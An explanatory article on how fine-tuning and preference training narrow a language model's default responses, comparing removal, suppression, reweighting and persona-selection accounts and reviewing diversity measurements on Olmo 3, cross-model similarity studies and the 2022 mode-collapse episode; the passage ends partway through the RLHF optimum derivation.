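# How fine-tuning narrows a language model's default responses

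## Default responses and four accounts of how training narrows them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It also narrows the model's output. When given the same request many times, the assistant produces answers that are much more alike than the original model's continuations. Researchers dispute what happened to the other answers. Training may have destroyed the mechanisms that produced them, blocked those mechanisms, or only made the answers rarer. The difference matters to anyone trying to recover those answers or remove them permanently.

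A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A program generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Each answer is therefore one draw from a distribution over continuations.

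A *base model* is a model trained only to predict text and not yet fine-tuned into an assistant. *Post-training* is all the training after that. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the two on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

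Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Write a short story about a lost dog." A base model might continue this line as a list of classroom exercises, a forum post from a pupil who wants help, or a story, and the story might be cheerful, bleak or a parody. An assistant nearly always writes a story. Suppose also that the dog always comes home in the assistant's stories, and that nobody has seen it write one in which the dog dies.

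### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in an example given the tokens before it. The loss function is the same as in pretraining; only the data differ. According to Lambert, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and the later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million. SFT contains no examples of what to avoid, but probabilities sum to one, so if the example stories end with a homecoming, other endings become less likely.

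Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair, it widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured against the starting model.

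In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The model produces several answers to each problem, training shifts probability towards the ones that passed, and this repeats, often over the same problems. No program can check a dog story in this way, so this stage affects dog stories only indirectly.

### What a model gives by default and what it can still give

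The *default repertoire* is the set of responses a model gives with appreciable probability to an ordinary prompt, without other intervention. It is smaller than the set of responses that someone could get from the model by trying. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make this distinction for contested values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They use the term default collapse for the concentration of ordinary answers on one perspective. They separately measure in-context steerability, the model's ability to take up another perspective when instructed. Neither property implies the other. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default may switch easily once a user mentions being vegan.

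The simplest way to see responses other than the default is to sample more often. If a kind of response has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, 16 draws have only about a 15% chance of producing it, and a 95% chance takes roughly 300 draws. Many responses that seem absent would therefore appear with more draws. In Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the base version of the open model Olmo 3 solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems per attempt, but at least one of its 16 attempts was right on at least 94% of them. Sampling settings also matter. Karouzos and colleagues followed the common practice of drawing only from the most probable tokens, in their case those that together made up 95% of the probability. An opening word too unlikely to make this cut-off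 never appears, however many draws one takes.

Changing the prompt changes the distribution, since every probability in the product above depends on $x$. A user can ask for a sad ending, or supply the first half of a bleak story. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports an example. In 30 support conversations, GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back advice. Adding one instruction, to reflect and validate and to give no advice unless asked, brought GPT-5 back to GPT-4.1's level, and AI judges from two other developers confirmed the direction of the effect. The authors conclude that the ability was latent. They make no claim about what in GPT-5's training had hidden it, which they could not test from outside the company.

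A researcher with access to the network can also intervene while it runs. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, its *activations*. A *direction* is a vector in the space of these lists whose strength correlates with a behaviour and may cause it. If $a$ is the activations and $v$ is a direction of length one, the strength of the direction is the dot product $a \cdot v$. *Steering* adds the direction by replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ for some amount $\alpha$, while *ablation* removes it by replacing $a$ with $a - (a \cdot v)\,v$. If the behaviour changes, the direction plays some part in causing it. Many studies find their directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

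Finally, one can train the model a little more and count how many examples it needs before the response returns. Because this training changes the model, a success shows that the response was easy to restore, but not whether any prompt could have produced it without the extra training.

### Four accounts of a missing response

On the *removal* account, training destroys the machinery that produced a response, so the assistant can no longer write a story in which the dog dies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a usable standard for removal: restoring an ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Fine-tuning commonly causes some kind of loss. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), the score on at least one benchmark collapsed in 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task. One small model, for example, did much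 worse at mathematics after training on medicine. A collapsed score does not establish removal, though, and the paper notes that fine-tuning may "overwrite, distort, or suppress" what the model had learned.

In the *suppression* account, the machinery for a response survives training, but a separate internal signal blocks its output. The request, or the half-formed sad ending, triggers activity that stops the model from writing that ending. Many authors use the word more loosely, calling an ability suppressed once they have recovered it, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* even counts complete removal as "capability suppression". Showing suppression in the strict sense requires evidence of the blocking signal.

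*Reweighting* needs no such signal. Training shifts probability among responses, and the sad ending is simply less likely than before. For preference optimisation the mathematics gives this account a precise form. The RLHF objective is to maximise the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Lambert works through the derivation of the best possible solution, $\pi^{*}$. Under it, the odds between any two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt are:

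$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \cdot e^{\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the starting odds by an exponential of the gap in reward. Suppose the starting model wrote happy and sad endings equally often, every happy ending earns half a point more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds in favour of a happy ending then become $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1, so a mild preference among raters has turned an even split into a near-certainty. Sad endings remain possible because an exponential never reaches zero, but about nine times in ten, a set of 16 samples would contain none. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the formula doesn't describe how the network implements it.

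*Character selection* puts the change one level up. A base model has learned to write in the voices of many different authors and speakers, and training settles which of these characters it plays; Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the view at length. The probability of a response is then a mixture over characters $c$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

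In the character-selection account, training changes the weights $P(c \mid x)$, the probability of each character $c$ given the prompt $x$, but largely doesn't change what each character would write. Dogs in the assistant's stories come home because a warm, encouraging helper tells that sort of story, and the grim novelist who would have killed the dog is rarely selected. Character selection is formally a special case of reweighting, since the mixture of characters is itself a probability distribution. It has a separate name because it makes a stronger prediction, that responses belonging to the same character become more or less likely together even when no training example connected them.

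Different accounts may fit different responses from the same model. For example, training could have destroyed an obscure skill, specifically blocked instructions for making weapons, and made sad endings rare without blocking them.

### The control-layer picture

People often picture fine-tuning as a thin layer of restraint over a wild base model, and they often compare it to inhibition in the brain. This is a strong form of the suppression account. On this view, the restraint is a separable part of the network, the base model underneath is unchanged, and disabling that part releases what it held back.

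One version of the first claim is trivially true. A fine-tuned model's weights are the base weights plus a change, so subtracting the whole change returns the base model exactly, even if training rebuilt every circuit. The control-layer picture is testable only if it specifies a smaller part of the change that one could switch off to bring back the dead dog while the model still answers in the format of an assistant.

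The best early evidence for such a part comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They too began with a request for a story, one that a five-year-old would understand, and asked whether fine-tuning slightly changes an unwanted capability, deletes it or strengthens a competing one. To find out, they built small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. One network counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, on strings where the two counts always differed by a fixed number. Such a network can keep its old counter and add the fixed number at the end. They call this kind of add-on a wrapper.

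Across their experiments, wrappers were common and often confined to a small part of the network. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old ability and eliminated the new one. A simple classifier applied to the activations could still recover the old answers, and further training revived the old behaviour within a few steps. So each of the three claims has been true of some network. However, these were toy networks, and the fine-tuning used learning rates well below those of pretraining. The team also tested language models trained on simple children's stories. These models are more realistic but still very different from a commercial assistant.

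The scale of post-training matters mostly for the claim that the base model is unchanged, an assumption that becomes weaker as post-training gets heavier. Lambert describes post-training as largely eliciting abilities the base model already has, but limits that view to lighter training recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base, and Lambert expects post-training's share of computation to keep growing.

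### Four tests and what each account predicts

| Account | Many samples | Changed prompt | Brief further training | Ablation of an internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The response stays absent however many draws one takes | No wording brings it back | Slow return, at about the cost of teaching a model that never had it | No return |
| Suppression | Absent or rare while the block is active; an incomplete block leaks | Returns if the new prompt does not set off the block | Fast return | Returns at once, with the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact |
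| Reweighting | Appears at a low, steady rate | Returns when the prompt makes it more probable | Usually fast return, slower the further its probability fell | No single signal restores it |
| Character selection | Appears rarely, along with other marks of a different character | Returns most easily when the prompt calls for a different character | Fast return, with unrelated traits of that character | Removing the direction that carries the character releases many responses together |

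Suppression, reweighting and character selection all predict that a suitable prompt or a little training will bring back the sad ending. Success on either test is therefore strong evidence against removal, but it does little to show which of the other three accounts is right. In the GPT-5 result, for example, one instruction restored the restraint. Before that instruction, the model might have been blocking restraint, giving it a low probability, or playing a more meddlesome character.

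A prompt's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the response it failed to produce may be only a few training steps away. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained a model on 579 worked solutions to mathematics problems, repeating each about eight times, and then gave it a short, aggressive course of ordinary instruction tuning. Its accuracy on competition problems fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, even though Sheikh forced it to begin every answer by reasoning. Appending "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered 41% of the loss relative to a comparison model, which was little enough to count as lost competence under a criterion Sheikh had registered in advance. But a single update of training on reasoning then raised accuracy to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on chat answers with almost no mathematics in them worked as well, so the extra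 training was hardly re-teaching the subject. Sheikh describes the reasoning as suppressed rather than erased. The results support the claim that it was not erased, but Sheikh did not look for a signal that was suppressing it.

Dierking and colleagues found the same disagreement between tests. They trained a Llama model towards one side of a series of value disputes until it would no longer choose the opposing answer on instruction. By then it also could not identify which of two answers expressed the opposing view. Brief training on that recognition task alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the trained default mostly stayed in place. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, which may account for part of the gain. Some intermediate versions of their models no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question but could still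 argue for it in their own words, so failure on one prompt does not show that a model has lost the ability to express a view.

Ablation distinguishes suppression from reweighting better than the other methods, but its results can mislead. The removed direction may carry the assistant's whole character instead of a block on one response. Removing it may also damage the computation and change the output without releasing a suppressed response, so a careful experimenter also removes random directions for comparison. If ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence against a block, since the block could be spread over several directions. Steering gives even weaker evidence of a block, because pushing a model towards gloom may well make it write that the dog died even if nothing had been suppressing that response.

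When ablation restores a missing response, it helps to record what else changes. If the sad ending comes back and the assistant stays as polite and well organised as before, the natural reading is that a dedicated block was suppressing that ending. If the model also starts swearing, claims to be human and stops using bulleted lists, the experimenter has probably changed the persona the model writes as.

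## Measuring the narrowing and finding the training stage behind it

Researchers measure narrowing by giving a model the same prompt many times and scoring how much its answers differ. They repeat the measurement on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to find the stage at which the differences shrink. A score based on wording can miss narrowing, because an assistant may tell the same dog story in different words each time and the score would rate those stories as varied.

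### Four measures of diversity

Karouzos and colleagues used four scores to follow the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. For *lexical diversity*, the variety of wording, they counted n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Suppose the answers to a prompt contain $T$ n-grams in total, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ entries. The score is:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

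The denominator is the expected number of different items in $T$ random draws from $V$ possibilities. It corrects for length, because longer answers contain more distinct n-grams by chance. The final figure is the average for $n$ from 1 to 5.

*Semantic diversity* is variety of meaning. An embedding model, a separate network, turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ of length one, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for unrelated texts. For $K$ answers, semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

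$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

*Logical diversity* is disagreement between answers. Two dog stories can have similar embeddings even though the dog survives in one and dies in the other. To detect this, Karouzos and colleagues ran pairs of answers through a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they took the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, then subtracted the average over all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. The method compares sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look less consistent than they are.

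The *Vendi score* expresses semantic diversity as an effective number of different answers. One puts the cosine similarities of all pairs into a $K \times K$ table and divides every entry by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix add up to one, and each is the share of the answers' variation that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

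It is 1 when all the answers are identical and $K$ when they are all unrelated. Suppose that three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them. The matrix is:

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and two zeros. Their entropy is $-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.56$, so the set contains about $e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$ effective answers. This is slightly fewer than two because one of the two kinds of answer is rarer.

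The average distance between these four answers is 0.5, since three of the six pairs are identical and three are unrelated. Four answers that each differed from all the others by 0.5 would have the same average, but their Vendi score would be about 2.9. Unlike the average, the Vendi score therefore distinguishes three copies and an outlier from four moderately different answers. But both scores use the same embeddings, so when they agree, as they mostly do for Olmo 3, neither independently confirms the other.

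### The stages of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and a checkpoint from every stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

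The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same kinds of stages, but their examples came from a broader set of sources, including three versions of GPT. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and they differ in what was rewarded or how long the training lasted.

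Averaged over the tasks, semantic diversity was 0.32 in the base model, 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8, out of a possible 16. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
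|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised fine-tuning, while much of Instruct's came in DPO. Since the two lines use the same methods, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the method alone does not determine at which stage the loss occurs, and point to the training data. In their explanation, Think learned to imitate two similar teachers and had little variety left for DPO to remove.

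In the Instruct row, supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Instruct's own supervised fine-tuning raised the share of the base model's diversity that was retained from 38% to 62%. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning on broad data can widen a narrowed model, but it does not show how much the same data would have narrowed a fresh base model. It also does not show whether the lost variety had survived inside the Think model, since 2.2 million examples are enough to teach a great deal anew. The two datasets differ both in whether they include reasoning and in the number of teachers, so we cannot tell from this study which difference mattered.

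The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the reward and the task. RL-Zero models rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%. The 99% average includes large changes in both directions. The model's semantic diversity fell from 0.32 to 0.18 on a set of general instructions but doubled on a test of predicting what code does. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning had little effect on most tasks but removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems.

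Lexical and semantic diversity often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6. Part of the lexical rise may be an artefact, since base models sampled cautiously tend to repeat the same sentences, which lowers their lexical diversity. But the semantic fall is large, and a user who judged variety by vocabulary would miss it.

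Logical diversity on the story prompts barely fell in Think, from 1.16 to 1.12, so its stories still contradicted one another in their details. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, but its answers still contradicted one another, whereas Instruct's answers came to agree more than they contradicted. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of opinions or incoherence. None of the four scores shows which opinions disappeared.

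### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of correct answer

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety in the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, the model is answering correctly in fewer ways than before.

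The share of the loss that remained among correct answers was 83% on instructions with checkable formatting requirements, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. On that last set, nearly all the apparent narrowing came from faulty programs disappearing.

Text embeddings may miss differences between programs, so the study also compared the structure of correct code. The structural distance, where 0 means identical, was 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models. This suggests Think's correct programs are more alike than the embeddings indicate, but the two figures come from different sets of problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

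A more practical check is majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers and helps only if the model's errors are scattered. On school mathematics, voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra, a Think model with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15% from voting, against 7% for the Think model. On a test of popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

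No program can mark a story as correct, so this method cannot determine how much of the lost variety in stories was a worthwhile loss. An AI judge preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The training probably made individual stories better for readers, though someone who read many of them would notice the sameness.

### Visible reasoning and chat templates

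Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models' answers vary less only because the models write out their reasoning first. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer directly, and they measured only the final answers in both conditions. On most tasks, switching off the reasoning did not restore diversity. Semantic diversity went from 0.051 to 0.052 on school mathematics, for example, and from 0.09 to 0.10 on contested values. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and by 32% on geometry. They conclude that the narrowing is in the trained weights.

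They state that diversity did not recover in any case, but their task-by-task figures show that it did for summaries. On summaries of forum posts, the finished Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. The quality of those news summaries fell by nearly half, so some of the added variety may come from bad summaries. The conclusion seems sound for mathematics and questions of value, but doubtful for summaries.

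Another part of the format is the chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. Developers train assistants on text in this format, and chat products add the markers automatically. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that such templates reduce the variety of meanings and topics in the output of instruction-tuned models. They compared chat templates only with simpler prompts and scored single replies automatically, so the size of the effect under other kinds of prompting is unknown. But their result means some of an assistant's narrowness depends on the markers around the request. Any comparison that gives the assistant a chat template and the base model plain text changes both the format and the weights. Running the assistant with and without its template would separate their effects.

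### Sameness within and across models

The Olmo study covers a single model family. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared more than 70 models from many developers and analysed 25 of them in detail. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each request from each model. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the answers was above 0.8.

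Different models resembled one another almost as closely. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average.

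Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, alignment training, memorisation, or contamination of the data with other models' output. Their main results compare finished models with each other, not with their base models, so they do not measure how much of the similarity post-training added.

Whether a model's answers count as unusually similar also depends on the baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will exceed that, because they share a topic and a format. A stricter baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river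 and to a thief. They measured this on the original study's data, grouping the answers by idea once with a clustering method and once with a language model. Typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8.

Even so, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implies. A more cautiously worded version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the figure for unrelated requests as a guide to scale rather than a matched baseline.

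This finding affects how to read a Vendi score. If 16 answers all expressed different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be about 3.9, not 16. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the figure does not carry over exactly to Olmo 3. Still, the base model's 3.4 effective answers should not be read as three or four ideas.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of 25 models' answers, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. Much of this variety came from answers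 that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed 2,150 of the original study's answers, of which 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving.

The models clearly concentrate on one metaphor, although less common ones still appear. It is unclear whether people would concentrate on it less, since people have compared time to a river since ancient times and neither study has a usable human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a sample from online workers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

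They also tested whether a different prompt makes the answers more varied. For example, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery considerably raised the diversity of the embeddings. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% in the two strongest variants. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance, and the proportion of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. These results suggest that a prompt can reverse at least part of the concentration, though the prompts did not clearly add new ideas. Karouzos and colleagues claim that diversity loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but they tested only the removal of reasoning.

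### Do post-trained models still resemble people?

Researchers often want a model's answers to vary as people's do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Their data covered 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript of a session and measured the probability it assigned to each response the participant made. Their score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

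This score penalises overconfidence. Suppose 70% of people press one key and 30% press another. A model that predicts a 70:30 split scores 0.61, while a model that gives the first key 95% scores 0.93, even though both models favour the same key and would be right equally often.

Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models did in nearly every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues express the difference as an effect size, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both small by the usual conventions. In the Qwen family, the effect size for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models improved with each generation.

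Training changed which responses the models favoured, as well as making them more certain. Binz and colleagues found a change in how often the models' favourite responses matched people's. If training had only made the models more certain, as in the example of the two keys, that rate would have stayed the same. The change in favourites is hard to reverse by adjusting the sampling settings, which make the favourite more or less dominant but don't replace it.

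Fine-tuning can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on earlier psychology experiments, improved on tasks outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28. Like the two Olmo lines, it shows that the content of further training matters, as well as whether it happens. Adding a participant's age, nationality and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference to how well base or post-trained models predicted individuals. That result doesn't show whether such details could restore the variety of a whole population.

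### The 2022 mode-collapse episode

Researchers sometimes attribute narrowing to a training method without knowing whether the developer used it. In 2022, users of OpenAI's models noticed that text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model, was far more repetitive than davinci, an older base model. They called this *mode collapse*, a term from image generation for a network that keeps producing the same few kinds of picture. When a user asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no single answer. Asked for a random number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, and on variants of the request its top choice received between about 10% and 70% of the probability. It also predicted that a die described as fair would usually land on the same number.

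In November 2022, OpenAI's documentation showed that text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. The training examples were human demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Observers had blamed RLHF for the model's excessive certainty because OpenAI described the model as a version of InstructGPT, which it had introduced in a paper on RLHF. A method that rewards good answers also seemed a likely cause of excessive certainty.

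OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. When users repeated the request for a random number, text-davinci-003 did not show the same fixation on 97. Testers tried a few more prompts and found no consistent ordering of the models by certainty. On one prompt, the base model was the most certain. The testers also learned that davinci was the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built both newer models on code-davinci-002.

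The correction does not rule out a role for RLHF. An OpenAI researcher said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, and RLHF may have shaped some of those. In another case at OpenAI, a model trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. Many different stories can lead to a wedding, so such a model can remain unpredictable from word to word, and measuring its certainty about the next token could miss the problem. Repetitive output is not specific to one training method, since supervised fine-tuning alone can produce it, as better-documented results from the Think line of Olmo 3 later confirmed. Determining whether the training objective explains the concentration requires looking at the mathematics of each method.

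Some of the original observations were also weaker than they first appeared. When another user repeated the question about bugs, the model began its reply in the evasive way about 36% of the time, rather than nearly always. Given the transcript of a Python program that prints a random number, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did, but this improvement largely disappeared when the same code appeared inside a chat. The ability to predict an even spread had therefore survived the training, and the conversational format affected whether the model used it.

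Some of the concentration is also defensible. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's evidence makes it 80% likely. A base model imitating various authors might write "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in 20%. A helpful answerer should say "probably" every time, because that tells the user more than a randomly chosen "yes" or "no". If an embedding model gave "yes" and "no" a similarity of zero, eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers would have a Vendi score of about 1.65, while ten "probably" answers would be more useful but score only 1.

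This defence applies to questions where a single answer can express the uncertainty. It does not justify evasion about whether bugs are real, since the evidence on that question is not divided. It also does not cover the random number or the dog story, because a user who asks for a random number wants any number to be possible, and no single ending to a dog story can represent all the others.

### Errors to avoid when comparing models

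Several mistakes can make training appear to have narrowed a model more or less than it did.

- Comparing models at different temperatures. Temperature is a sampling setting that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=0.6$, odds of 3 to 1 become about 6 to 1, so a base model sampled at 1.0 will look more diverse than an assistant sampled at 0.6 even if their underlying probabilities are the same. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0, so they probably understated the variety that the base model shows in normal use.

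- Assuming that a higher temperature would undo the narrowing. If a model favours one token by 99 to 1, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves odds of about 10 to 1. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short background note, goes further and calls temperature useless after preference training. That is too strong as a general rule, though Jiang and colleagues did find a limited benefit. They raised the temperature to 2 and excluded the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

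- Ignoring length. Instructions that change what a model writes often change how much it writes, and this can affect a diversity score. The median length of answers to Schaeffer and colleagues' rewritten prompts ranged from 0.74 to 3 times the original. In their case length did not explain the result, because the prompt with the largest gain in diversity produced the shortest answers.

- Treating diversity as a benefit in itself. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. An AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. Someone choosing a model on diversity alone would choose one that had improved much less.

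- Measuring a stage against the wrong starting point. The comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci had this flaw, and so does a reading of the Olmo table in which supervised fine-tuning narrowed the Instruct line. The right comparison is with the checkpoint that entered the stage.

- Generalising from one family. All the stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3 come from models with 7 billion parameters and from particular datasets. Earlier studies that Karouzos and colleagues review placed the main loss in DPO for stories, in the reward step for other creative tasks and in supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Differences in training data could explain much of that disagreement, but testing this would require training the same base model on several datasets while holding the method fixed.

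## Working out whether the training objective alone explains it

Preference training can make an answer rare without any mechanism that blocks it. Researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer for an ideally trained model, then check how closely real training matches these probabilities.

### The best solution under the RLHF objective

RLHF searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises:

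$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

As in the earlier odds formula, $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how much reward each unit of divergence costs. The best solution is:

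$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

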